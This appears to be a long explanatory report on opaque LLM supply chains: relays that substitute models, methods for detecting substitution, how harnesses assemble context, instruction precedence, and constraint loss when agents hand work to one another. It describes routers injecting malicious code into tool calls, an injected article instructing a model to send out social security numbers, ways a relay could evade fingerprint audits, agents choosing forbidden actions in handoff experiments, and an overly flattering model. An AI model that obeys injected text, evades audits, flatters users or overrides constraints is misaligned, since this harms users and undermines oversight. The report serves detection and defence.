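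Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. They flagged six of the nine relays again, along with two new ones. They did not flag the other three this time, one of which had shown only a small gap in the first round. One of the newly flagged relays charged the official price. Its GPT-6 Astra had scored slightly above the official version in the first round but scored 25 percentage points below it in the second. Some of its answers stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while others answered the same question correctly. This would fit a relay that had begun to send part of its traffic to an older model. The researchers did not repeat the official test on its own to see how often flags appear or disappear by chance, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

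### Altered commands, disabled tools and extra tokens

For an agent, a wrong command may matter more than a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues examined whether relays could attack agents. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that they tested 28 paid and 400 free routers, and that one paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls. A harness that runs such a call gives the attacker whatever access the agent has.

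Wu and colleagues also looked for injected content but could not confirm any. They sent ordinary requests for code and installation instructions and screened 3,332 responses for misspelt package names, hidden commands, suspicious web addresses and encoded text. On inspection, all the flagged items turned out to be harmless suggestions or screening errors.

The two results are compatible because the studies gave the relays different opportunities to attack. Wu and colleagues sent single requests, ran none of the returned commands and gave the relays no secrets to steal. Their tests would have missed a relay that attacks only after a long conversation or once it has access to a password or a working tool.

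The samples differ too. Most of the routers in the April study were free, whereas all 20 relays in the later one charged for access. If one paid relay in 28 inserts malicious code, a random sample of 20 would contain no such relay about half the time. Collecting many responses does little to change this, since they all came from the same few companies. Wu and colleagues calculate that the true rate of confirmed injections is probably below 0.09 per cent of responses, but this assumes that the responses are independent and applies only to requests like the ones they sent.

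The researchers did find relays that returned tool calls the requests had not allowed. Some requests described a dummy tool and told the model not to use it. Four relays still returned a total of 30 calls to that tool, 24 of them from a single relay. A fifth relay returned two calls to a web search that the request had not offered. The official APIs returned no such calls, and neither did the relays in the second round. The researchers' software did not run any of the calls. The researchers could not tell whether a relay had removed the restriction, a host had ignored it, or a conversion between formats had garbled it.

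The token counts suggest that some relays add text to requests. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. One short question was 36 tokens at the official API but about 4,420 at three of the relays, each of which listed exactly 4,224 of them as cached. A relay that adds the same long system prompt to the start of every request and caches it could report such a figure, but so could a relay that inflates its counts.

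Six relays let customers check their balance, and at all six the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent, so a customer who checked only the price per token would find nothing wrong with the bill. Only one of the six was among the five relays with large surpluses. At that relay's listed rates, the input for that short question would cost about 0.09 US cents, compared with 0.005 cents for 36 tokens. These sums are tiny, but an agent may send thousands of requests in a day.

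### How many questions a test needs

A deployer who suspects a relay of sending traffic to another model can test it as Wu and colleagues did, by sending the same questions to the relay and to the official API. The number of questions needed depends mostly on how much of the traffic the relay diverts.

Suppose the official model answers 95 per cent of the test questions correctly and the substitute 45 per cent. If the relay replaces 10 per cent of its traffic, the expected accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 per cent. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of questions for each side:

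*n* = (*z*₁₋α + *z*₁₋β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the accuracies of the official API and the relay. The two *z*-values set the acceptable errors. A one-sided test that wrongly flags an honest relay 5 per cent of the time has *z*₁₋α = 1.645, and an 80 per cent chance of catching a dishonest one requires *z*₁₋β = 0.842. This gives

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 340.

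The tester therefore needs about 340 questions per side. Other shares of replaced traffic give very different numbers.

| Share of traffic replaced | Expected accuracy | Questions per side |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.5% | about 1,160 |
| 10% | 90% | about 340 |
| 25% | 82.5% | about 76 |
| 50% | 70% | about 26 |
| 100% | 45% | about 8 |

The last figure is rough because the formula relies on an approximation that is unreliable for very small samples. Full substitution by a much weaker model is still clearly easy to catch, but a small amount of partial substitution is not. Halving the replaced share from 10 to 5 per cent more than triples the number of questions needed, because the formula squares the gap in accuracy.

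The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Asking 25 questions five times each gives 125 answers but less information than asking 125 different questions, because a model that fails a question once tends to fail it again. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their *p*-values too optimistic.

A substitute that resembles the official model is much harder to detect than the one in the example. Wu and colleagues mixed real answers from official and cheaper models in known proportions and ran their test on the mixtures. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-6 Astra in a quarter of the answers, the test detected it every time. When GPT-6 Luna, which is closer to Astra, replaced the same share, the test detected it in 4 per cent of the simulations. This rose to 78 per cent when Luna supplied half the answers. These rates probably overstate how well the test works,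 because the researchers used the same cheaper models to help choose the questions. The test never flagged mixtures that contained only official answers in 1,000 simulations for each model.

### Detecting a substitute from text alone

Counting right and wrong answers discards most of the information in them, because two models can both answer correctly in different words. Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin published in 2025, compares a batch of answers from the suspected service with a batch from the genuine model and checks whether both could come from one distribution. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues with known models, it wrongly flagged genuine endpoints in 4.7 per cent of decisions and missed 18.7 per cent of the substitutes. Another method, the rank-based uniformity test, generates many answers to the same prompt with the genuine model and checks where the service's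 answer ranks among them. If the service runs the genuine model, every rank should be about equally likely.

Honest hosts can serve the same model with different settings, which makes it harder to test whether a host has substituted another model. Many set their own temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. They may also cut off unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or add a default system prompt, usually without documenting it. A test that compares every host with one reference version will flag some honest hosts for these settings alone. If the tester loosens the test enough to avoid this, it may no longer detect a substitute that handles a tenth of the traffic.

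*API-TAIL*, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is an attempt to solve this problem. The tester needs the weights of the claimed model and runs them on a local machine. For every token *y*ₜ in an answer from the service, the local model gives a probability *q*(*y*ₜ). The token's surprisal is *s*ₜ = −log *q*(*y*ₜ), which is large if the model considers the token unlikely. The local model also gives the average surprisal to expect at that point, *H*ₜ, and its variance, σₜ². The score of the whole answer is

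*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Suppose the surprisals in an answer add up to 52, the expected total is 40 and the variances add up to 9. Then *z* = (52 − 40)/√9 = 4, so the answer is far more surprising than the claimed model's answers normally are.

The host's settings tend to shift the scores of all answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The method therefore first looks for the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to about zero, which removes most of the common shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for that count, the tester generates batches of answers with the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings, finds the count that only 5 per cent of batches exceed under each setting, and uses the highest of these counts. In the experiments, the limit for short answers from the Qwen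 model was 7 out of 200.

Mei and colleagues tried the method on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, at 26 ordinary endpoints of the relay OpenRouter. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent at each endpoint. The researchers had classed the endpoints as honest from the providers' own information and a short check, so the figure is valid only if no endpoint was cheating.

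Mei and colleagues tested detection by mixing real answers from substitute models into answers from the claimed one. With 200 requests and 10 per cent of the answers replaced, their method caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length. The older tests caught none of it in the cases where the researchers compared them, but the researchers had adapted those tests themselves and required them to tolerate the same range of settings that an honest provider might use. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

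The method was weakest at detecting substitution by the previous release of the same model. When Qwen3.6-27B supplied 10 per cent of the short answers, the method detected it only 33 to 42 per cent of the time. With long answers, the detection rate rose to 69 per cent for one provider's version, but the method almost never detected the version on the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. A relay trying to save money unnoticed could substitute a closely related model like this one.

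*API-TAIL* needs the model's weights, which is a bigger limitation in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so a deployer cannot use *API-TAIL* on the relays that Wu and colleagues tested.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin's method, IRIS, also works for closed models. The tester prompts the model for a random number or a short random string. Language models are poor at randomness, and each has its own biases, such as producing certain digits more often or avoiding long runs of the same symbol. The tester first collects such strings from the official model and likely substitutes, and trains a classifier on 179 features of the strings. The classifier then estimates how likely a new string is to have come from the official model.

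For full substitution, the method averages these estimates over several requests. For partial substitution, it counts "tells", strings that would be unusual for the official model. The count also gives an estimate of the replaced share:

ε̂ = (*f* − α) / (*q* − α)

Here *f* is the proportion of tells in the suspected service's answers, α is the proportion in the official model's, and *q* is the proportion in the substitute's. With invented values of α = 0.02, *q* = 0.62 and *f* = 0.20, the estimate is 0.18/0.60, or 30 per cent.

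Looking for tells can take fewer requests than comparing averages. If the official model almost never produces a certain kind of string, a single occurrence is strong evidence of replacement, so the tester only has to wait for one. The number of requests needed then grows roughly with 1/ε, compared with almost 1/ε² in the table above. In one analysis of commercial models, the researchers needed about 64 requests to detect a replaced share of 5 per cent, 32 for 10 per cent and 16 for 20 per cent. The version they recommend for actual use is more cautious about false alarms and loses some of this advantage.

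That version used 80 requests. The researchers mixed answers from 17 models on OpenRouter, replacing 30 per cent of each stream with answers from a substitute model. The test detected the substitution 85 per cent of the time on average and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of streams with no substitution. Its estimates of the replaced share were off by about 4 percentage points. When the tester had not sampled the substitute model beforehand, the detection rate fell only to 78 per cent.

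The average covers 218 of the 272 possible pairs of official model and substitute. The researchers had excluded the other 54 as too hard to tell apart. Many of the substitutes in those pairs were close relatives of the official model, like the previous release of Qwen that *API-TAIL* failed to detect. Each audit needs only a few short answers, but the tester must first buy samples from the official model and the candidates, and renew them as the models change.

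Requests for random strings also stand out among invoices. A relay that recognises them could send them to the genuine model and keep using the substitute for everything else. *API-TAIL* uses ordinary prompts, which are harder for a relay to detect. Other researchers have shown that a weaker model can be fine-tuned to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one.

### What a flag leaves open

A flag does not show which model ran. While preparing their questions, Wu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 answered 6 of 40 correctly when told to refuse questions it could not answer, and 20 of 40 without that instruction. A relay that adds a cautious system prompt could therefore fail an accuracy test without replacing the model. In *API-TAIL*, 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent of those with long answers flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt.

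Hosts can differ even when they run the same published model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers of one open-weight model in pairs and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. They attribute the differences to quantisation and to kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the calculations. A customer who changes hosts should probably expect some change in the answers, even if neither host has broken a promise.

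A flag also doesn't show which company caused the change. The tester sees only what the last relay returns. If that relay buys from a second one, which sends requests to a host, any of the three may have changed the model, the instructions or the settings. In the office manager's case, the accounting-software company may also have chosen a cheaper model itself.

It is even harder to determine why a relay substituted a model. The operator may want to save money, may have entered the wrong name in a configuration file, or may have been deceived by its own supplier. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint is sold as one model and its fingerprint matches another, but they explain that the term describes the mismatch, not the operator's intent.

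Some flags will be wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 relays substitute models, and a test catches all of them but has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It will flag those 5 and, on average, nearly 5 of the 95 that don't substitute models. A deployer should therefore repeat the test with fresh answers from the official model before accusing anyone. A relay that passes may still be using a close substitute, or may change its routing later.

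Wu and colleagues recommend that the customer's own software check every returned tool call and reject any that the request did not permit. This protection works even when the cause is unknown.

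## Instructions, memory and tool text that a product adds

Even if the relay and the host deliver the right model and change nothing, most of the text in the model's context comes from people other than the user. The office manager's second question was what instructions others had added to hers. Answering it requires knowing how the harness assembled that context.

### How Codex builds a context

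OpenAI has published the harness code for Codex, its coding agent, so outsiders can follow most of the process. As OpenAI describes it, the harness sends a server instructions, a list of tools and a list of messages, and the server arranges them into one prompt. For the request "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md", the prompt has up to eight items.

| Position | Item | Who supplies the text |
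|---|---|---|
| 1 | System message | OpenAI, from its server |
| 2 | Descriptions of the available tools | OpenAI, and the suppliers of any tools the user has connected |
| 3 | Instructions for the particular model | OpenAI, unless the user substitutes a file |
| 4 | Rules on file access, network access and when to ask permission | OpenAI, as part of the harness |
| 5 | Further developer instructions (optional) | Whoever wrote the user's configuration file |
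| 6 | Standing user instructions (optional) | The harness collects them from several sources |
| 7 | The working folder and the type of command line | The harness |
| 8 | The request | The user |

The user typed only the last item, which is seven words long. If the model responds with a command to read the file, the harness runs the command and appends three more items: the model's reasoning (partly encrypted), the command and the contents of the file. The typed request is then one item in eleven. When the user sends another message, the harness includes the whole earlier conversation with it.

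The office manager's share of the context would probably be small too. If her request is 40 tokens long, the product adds 8,000 tokens, and each step of the task adds another 1,000, she would have written 0.5 per cent of the context at the first step and 0.14 per cent after 20 more. Her request may still determine most of what the agent does, but she would have to read 28,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, to know what else the model received.

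Codex users have more control than most users. They can read the standard instructions in OpenAI's public code and replace them, but they can't learn the content of the system message from that code, because it comes from the server. Another company's server could arrange the same request in a different order.

Many products also add stored memory, which consists of notes or transcripts from earlier sessions, and retrieved documents, which are passages that a search program selects because they seem relevant to the request. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration assistant with a memory. In one session, a user mentions being vegetarian and on a tight budget. When the user asks about restaurants in the next session, the assistant brings the earlier session into the new context. This is convenient for choosing a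 restaurant, but the same mechanism could bring back a note that the office manager once approved a large payment to the same supplier.

Products also remove text. When a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model, OpenAI shortens it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives. Codex compacts long conversations into a shorter list of items. Either method could remove an instruction given at the start of a long task.

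### Which instructions take precedence

The sources in a context can contradict one another, so AI companies train their models to rank them. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, sets out the company's ranking (OpenAI, 2025). In the October 2025 version, root rules come first, and no message can override them. System-level rules, which only OpenAI can set, come next, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. A developer is a company that builds on OpenAI's models, such as the maker of the accounting software.

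Guidelines rank below the user's instructions and are defaults that context alone can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless someone higher up delegates it to them.

The model is supposed to apply the ranking in two steps. It first gathers all the instructions that might be relevant, from the Model Spec and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It then drops any instruction that conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher-ranked one, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake, and follows the rest.

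If the supplier's invoice contains the line "Approved, no confirmation needed", the office manager's 5,000-euro limit still applies, because the invoice reaches the model as a tool result and so has no authority. If the deployer uses the system prompt to tell the agent to pay known suppliers without asking, that instruction overrides the limit. The limit also stops applying if the office manager later writes "just pay whatever they send", because her newer instruction replaces the older one.

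All of this depends on labels that the application attaches to each message, which the model can't choose or check. OpenAI says the "user" label is also a catch-all for data that an application wants to give the model. In Codex, the note about the working folder carries that label, although the harness wrote it. If the bookkeeping product put a retrieved document under the same label without marking it as quoted or untrusted, the document would have the same rank as the office manager. Developers can also send messages labelled as the model's own that the model never wrote. The model also can't determine whether there is an end user apart from the developer, or what that person sees on the screen.

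Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is less strict about the order. Operators, its word for deployers, generally get more trust than users, but users keep some protections that operators cannot remove. Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information, not commands.

These documents describe what the companies want, but a model may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledged in the Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, even though the Model Spec prohibited this behavior. OpenAI attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented a set of tests that OpenAI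 uses to measure how well its models follow the document.

The ranking seems fairly stable. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from March 2026, describes the same basic idea. The changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list for the August 2026 revision concern other matters, such as teenagers and questions with false premises. The list does not mention confidential prompts either.

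### What a model may keep from the user

An office manager might ask the agent to show her the deployer's instructions if she suspects they overrode her own. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, an OpenAI model should normally decline, though it may tell her its model family, capabilities and tools. The text of system and developer messages is private by default, even if the developer has not asked for secrecy. OpenAI compares these messages to a customer-service representative's training manual, which the representative uses to answer questions but doesn't give to customers.

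A model can decline to reveal a hidden instruction without lying about it. If a hidden instruction forbids the word "delve" and a user asks whether the instructions mention it, the model should answer neither yes nor no. OpenAI comments on this example that the model should "refuse rather than lie".

A second rule, which matters more for the invoice, is that when hidden instructions substantially change the response, the model "must not quietly apply those instructions in a way that would mislead the user". In OpenAI's example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. By the same reasoning, a bookkeeping agent that cannot apply the 5,000-euro limit should say so before it pays.

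The deployer can switch this protection off by explicitly marking instructions as confidential. OpenAI permits the model to lie about such instructions as a last resort, when nothing else would protect them or when a user is clearly trying to trick the model into revealing them. The office manager therefore can't conclude much from the agent's silence, which could mean either that there was no conflicting instruction or that there was a confidential one.

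Anthropic's constitution likewise allows Claude to decline to share a system prompt. Claude may also decline to say which model a product is built on, but it should not deny being Claude or imply that it is a different model. Claude can therefore follow these rules and still leave the first of the office manager's six questions unanswered.

OpenAI's rules allow partial disclosure. In one example, a shop's instructions contain a refund policy and advice on using sympathetic language with customers who complain. The shop allows the model to share the policy but not the advice. OpenAI encourages developers to mark which instructions the model may share. A deployer that did so could let users see its payment rules without publishing the whole prompt.

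### Published prompts

Some companies publish their system prompts. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, and it promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic had been publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps since 2024.

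OpenAI publishes the instructions that it packages with Codex. For its models more generally, *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide by the University of California, San Francisco, lists the Model Spec as the main document that OpenAI has released about system instructions. The Model Spec contains rules for writing and interpreting such instructions, not the text that a given product sends. OpenAI has promised users of ChatGPT and its other consumer products insight into the important rules behind a model's behaviour, including significant changes that OpenAI makes through system messages. It encourages, but doesn't require, companies that build on its models to do the same.

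Those companies may not have all of the text either. OpenAI can insert system messages into a developer's request, and the developer may not know about them. The accounting-software company could therefore publish its whole prompt and still be unable to tell the office manager everything the model received.

Users also can't normally check that a published prompt matches the one the product is running. An unauthorised change like the one at xAI would show up in the published text only if someone updated that text, or if the product loaded its prompt directly from the public file. Even an accurate published prompt leaves out memory, retrieved documents and tool results, which vary from one task to the next.

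### Why it is hard to tell where an answer came from

Software converts the whole context into one sequence of tokens before the model processes it. Labels mark the boundaries between messages, but they don't record who first wrote each sentence inside a message. The model's answer may combine a rule from the system prompt, a figure from a tool and a partly relevant memory without identifying its sources. If the agent writes "this supplier does not require confirmation", the claim could come from the deployer, the invoice, an old conversation or the model's guess.

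Two examples in the Model Spec show that a message's label can be correct without showing who is giving the order. In one, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for a summary. The article ends with a request to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The request arrives in the user's message, although the user didn't write it and probably didn't read it. In the other, the user tells the agent to follow the instructions on a company wiki page that an outsider has altered. The page would ordinarily have no authority, but the user has just given it some. In both cases, OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask whether the user really wants the instructions followed.

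More detailed records of origin would help. OpenAI asks its models to preserve information about the source and sensitivity of data when they call tools that accept such information. But it says only that future systems may benefit from standard formats for tracking provenance, so most tools probably can't receive this information yet.

End users usually get a citation instead. They can check whether the cited page exists and whether it supports the claim, but a supporting page does not prove that the model relied on it. A model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and cite a page that happens to agree, or take a sentence from one page and cite another, and the link looks the same in each case.

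Even the parts that readers can check are often faulty. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters evaluate about 3,000 answers to news questions by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or wrong attributions, in 31 per cent of the answers. The answers date from mid-2025, so the rate may be quite different for current models, as it may be for subjects other than news.

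Some products now add a program to check citations. *The Trust and Transparency Problem in Commercial Agentic AI for Healthcare* (Moore, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Science, in which a reviewer agent checks citations, calculations and figures. Such checks may catch many errors, but Moore notes that customers of commercial platforms usually can't inspect exactly how these reviewers are configured.

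A citation may also be accurate but irrelevant to what the user needs to check. If the bookkeeping agent's report links to the invoice, the office manager can confirm that the supplier asked for 6,200 euros. She would need the purchase order to know whether that was the right amount, and neither document would show why the agent did not ask.

### One model with two scores

A model can score differently in different harnesses. On a public test of software repairs, Kimi K2.5 scored about eight points lower in Cursor's harness than Moonshot had reported. Other differences between the two evaluations may explain part of that gap. Still, a deployer who reads "Kimi K2.5" in a product description can't tell from the name which score to expect.

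A record that identifies the system behind an answer would have to include at least the model and harness versions, the instructions and the tools. Customers of commercial platforms rarely have all of these. Moore writes that they typically can't control or fully inspect system prompts, the choice of model for each request, context management, messages between agents or rules for retrying failed steps, among other things. A vendor can also change any of these without notice. Moore asks whether another laboratory could reproduce an agent's scientific analysis six months later, when the final figures and text are still available but the platform may have changed.

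Moore's article on healthcare research makes an argument but reports no measurements. He accepts that vendors have legitimate reasons to protect their designs and keep improving them. For work where reproducibility matters, he recommends open-source agent software and models that an institution runs itself, because the institution can then freeze every version and record each change. This would solve much of the problem for a hospital with its own engineers, but a small firm that buys bookkeeping software is unlikely to have that option.

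### Who receives the user's data

Text from the context can also reach other companies through connectors, which let an agent read or change data in outside services such as a calendar, a mailbox or a bank account. Each call to a connector can include details from the context, and the service may pass them on.

Kochar and colleagues trace this through a trip booking. A user asks an agent to book a trip, and the agent reads the user's calendar and delegates the booking to a travel company's agent. That agent calls a booking system and contacts a hotel's agent. The user's name and travel dates have then reached the travel company's agent, the hotel's agent and the booking system, as well as any relay in between. The user typically knows only about the first agent, and the later agents may be unable to identify the person they are working for.

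An agent with permission to browse could also send data to a service that nobody connected, without using a connector. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user gives an agent a social security number and an income and asks about a tax credit. The agent finds a page that recommends an "instant" check through a web address containing both numbers. Opening that address would send them to whoever runs the site.

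In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues examined the documented privacy controls available to users of 30 AI products from 18 companies. They counted 788 settings and actions, but coverage was uneven.

| Control | Products that document it |
|---|---|
| Opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Opt out of use for analytics or product improvement | 7 of 29 |
| Opt out of having people review the data | 6 of 30 |

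Only 40 per cent of the settings and actions came with a statement of what happens if the user does nothing. For opt-outs that require a request to the company, the share was 19 per cent. So a user who finds a control may still not know whether the practice is already on.

The researchers read policies and help pages from within the United States and did not test whether the controls work. They may have missed settings that appear only after logging in, under business contracts or in other countries. For example, an office manager in Europe could have more choices than the table suggests, and her employer's contract could add or remove some.

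Names such as "temporary" and "incognito" can also be misleading, because the chats are still stored for a time. Claude's incognito chats are kept for 30 days, Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours and Perplexity's incognito threads for 24 hours. Google also keeps everything sent to and from the Gemini API for 55 days to detect policy violations. If Gemini app users who have turned off activity storage submit feedback, Google still receives their last 24 hours of chats.

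For connectors, it matters when a product asks for consent. In one of the researchers' demonstrations, a user agrees to let a productivity assistant read files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds a tool that sends emails and another that tracks behaviour in the background. Without a further check, the agent can call both immediately, as though the original consent covered them. The researchers' version compares every tool call with a record of what the user agreed to, and keeps new kinds of tools off until the user approves them. The accounting-software company could use the same check before connecting the office manager's agent to a new payment service.

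Kochar and colleagues also tried sending the user's wishes along with the data. On the web, a browser can attach a signal called Global Privacy Control to every request, telling the site not to sell or share the visitor's data. The signal has legal force in California. In an agent system, no single point like the browser handles all the traffic, so the researchers' software attached the signal to each message between agents and each call to a tool. In one trial, an agent researched a phone on the sites of eight publishers. The publishers that honoured the signal stopped logging the agent's visits, but the company that supplied the language model kept recording which publishers the agent had called, in what order and with what questions.

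## What is lost when one agent hands work to another

The office manager's third question was what instructions the orchestrator gave the subagent, and whether they included the 5,000-euro limit. The orchestrator had her request in its context, but the subagent usually starts with a fresh context, so the only information it has about her request is what the orchestrator wrote in those instructions.

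In 2025, Cemri and colleagues analysed the failures of multi-agent systems and attributed a large share of them to agents losing or misreading what they pass to one another (cited in Yibo Liu, *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, 2026). Experiments in 2026 measured some of these losses more closely.

### From the request to the report

A single delegation involves at least three pieces of writing, and each can leave something out.

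| Text | Writer | Reader | What may drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Orchestrator | Subagent | The user's conditions and exact wording, findings from earlier steps |
| Summary | Subagent | Orchestrator | Doubts, failed searches, the evidence for a conclusion |
| Final report | Orchestrator | End user | Anything in the summary that seemed minor |

For the invoice, the orchestrator might write "Check this invoice against the purchase order and pay it if they match." This describes the subtask reasonably well but omits the limit. Suppose the subagent then finds an order for 5,900 euros, decides that delivery charges explain the other 300, and pays. It returns the summary "Invoice matches, 6,200 euros paid." The orchestrator can't tell from this summary that the match was a judgement, so it can't pass on any doubt about it.

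Compaction is a handoff from an agent to its later self. When the context is nearly full, the model writes a summary, the harness removes the older text, and the agent continues from the summary. According to Liu, a common design keeps a running summary and adds new material to it at each compaction. After three compactions, the model may have rewritten the user's first instruction three times, although the user has seen only one uninterrupted session.

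Compaction can be riskier than an ordinary handoff. The orchestrator still has the request after a handoff and can compare the subagent's answer with it, but after compaction no agent has the original wording in its context unless the harness has saved it and an agent looks it up.

### A missing field name

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models build agents for businesses. The model interviews a simulated customer about requirements, then produces the software. In the researchers' own harness, an orchestrator conducts the interview and a coding subagent writes most of the code. The subagent starts a new conversation at every call and receives only two free-text fields from the orchestrator, though it can also read files in the shared workspace.

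In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 was making an agent to check documents against company policy. According to the orchestrator's instructions, attached documents would arrive in a field named "file_data", but the orchestrator told the subagent that the document text "is whatever is in the input". The subagent had to guess the field's name. Its code looked for "content", "data" and "b64", so the finished agent never saw the documents it had to check.

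The researchers searched 292 builds by seven models for losses of this kind and found 29, or about 10 per cent, all involving the same field name. Only the 126 builds for tasks with attachments could lose that field, and 23 per cent of them did. Twenty-four of the losses occurred in the policy-checking task, whose specification had no separate section on the input format.

In that task, builds that lost the field scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others. The loss probably doesn't account for the whole gap. GPT-OSS-120B lost the field in 8 of its 18 builds with attachments, while Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never did, and weaker models also make more mistakes of other kinds.

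The count of 29 understates handoff losses in general. Srivastava and colleagues tracked the field name because a program can search for it, but they could not count the business rules or customers' answers that the orchestrator left out. They also blamed the subagent rather than the handoff whenever the orchestrator sent the name after the subagent had already written the code.

Some failures that look like handoff losses begin earlier. In 25 cases, the finished agent returned its results in the wrong format. In 19 of these, the orchestrator had never asked the customer which format to use. In the other six, the subagent had the right information but still made a mistake. So if the bookkeeping agent pays the wrong sum, the brief may not be the cause.

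### Requirements that turn into advice

A handoff can leave a detail, such as a field name, out of the brief. A constraint can also stay in the brief but stop working as a constraint. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1,296 trial runs. The runs repeated a set of invented office tasks across different kinds of handoff and six model configurations.

In one task, a company wants to send a vendor a summary before a deadline, but its security team has not approved it. A reviewer that sees all the information correctly reports the missing approval. The model then writes a handoff note, and an executor that cannot see the original rules chooses an action. In the example given, the note calls the approval a formality that need not delay the summary. The executor mentions that the approval is missing but asks to send the summary anyway.

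Sun and colleagues describe a constraint using four fields: that the action must stop, what condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do instead. They varied how the handoff note was produced and measured how often it weakened or omitted the constraint, and how often the executing agent chose a forbidden action.

| How the constraint reached the executor | Constraint weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
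|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed over several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed, with the fields kept | 27.8% | 0% |
| Worked into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Surrounded by repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |

Notes that left the approval to the next agent led to almost twice as many forbidden actions as notes compressed over several stages, even though the compressed notes were the most damaged, with nearly every constraint weakened. A note that leaves the approval to the next agent can look like permission, while a badly compressed note may be vague enough to make the executor hesitate.

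These percentages don't show how often commercial agents lose constraints. The researchers deliberately designed the conditions to put pressure on the constraint, and in some of them a single model response simulated the whole chain. They also told the executor to treat the note as authoritative and not to stop for a mere caveat. The models also differed widely. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning turned on did so in 58 per cent of episodes.

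However, the distinction between mentioning a constraint and keeping it in force seems sound. Five other models judged 240 of the notes but were not told how the notes had been produced, and their majority verdict agreed with the researchers' checking program in 93 per cent of cases. For the invoice, the orchestrator might write that the customer "likes to hear about larger payments". The brief would still mention her condition, but the subagent could pay first and tell her afterwards.

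### Summaries of summaries

In Sun and colleagues' tasks, the first agent already knew the constraint. Liu studied agents that still had to work something out and passed on incomplete knowledge.

Liu used 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, the player sees dials, buttons and lamps and has to discover which sequence of moves reaches the goal. Each attempt earns between 0 and 5 marks, and the layout changes between attempts, so a successor cannot just copy earlier moves. All the rules of any game fit in a 300-character note by its designer. A reference model reached the goal in 96 per cent of attempts with this note and in fewer than 1 per cent without it.

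Liu then compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight lives, the chain reached the level the single agent reached after about four lives, or after two and a half to three for two of the models.

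Two further arrangements show where the loss occurs. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores over the last four lives, on the ten games in which it lost the most.

| What the next player receives | Score |
|---|---|
| A 300-character note, written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note, written from the record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The record of every life, with no note | 4.29 |
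| Its own memory, since one agent plays all eight lives | 4.24 |

The score fell from 4.24 to 1.65, a total loss of 2.59 marks. A new agent with the full record did as well as the one that had played, so changing the agent did not lower the score. Compressing the record once lowered it by 0.82 marks. Writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82, about 70 per cent of the total loss.

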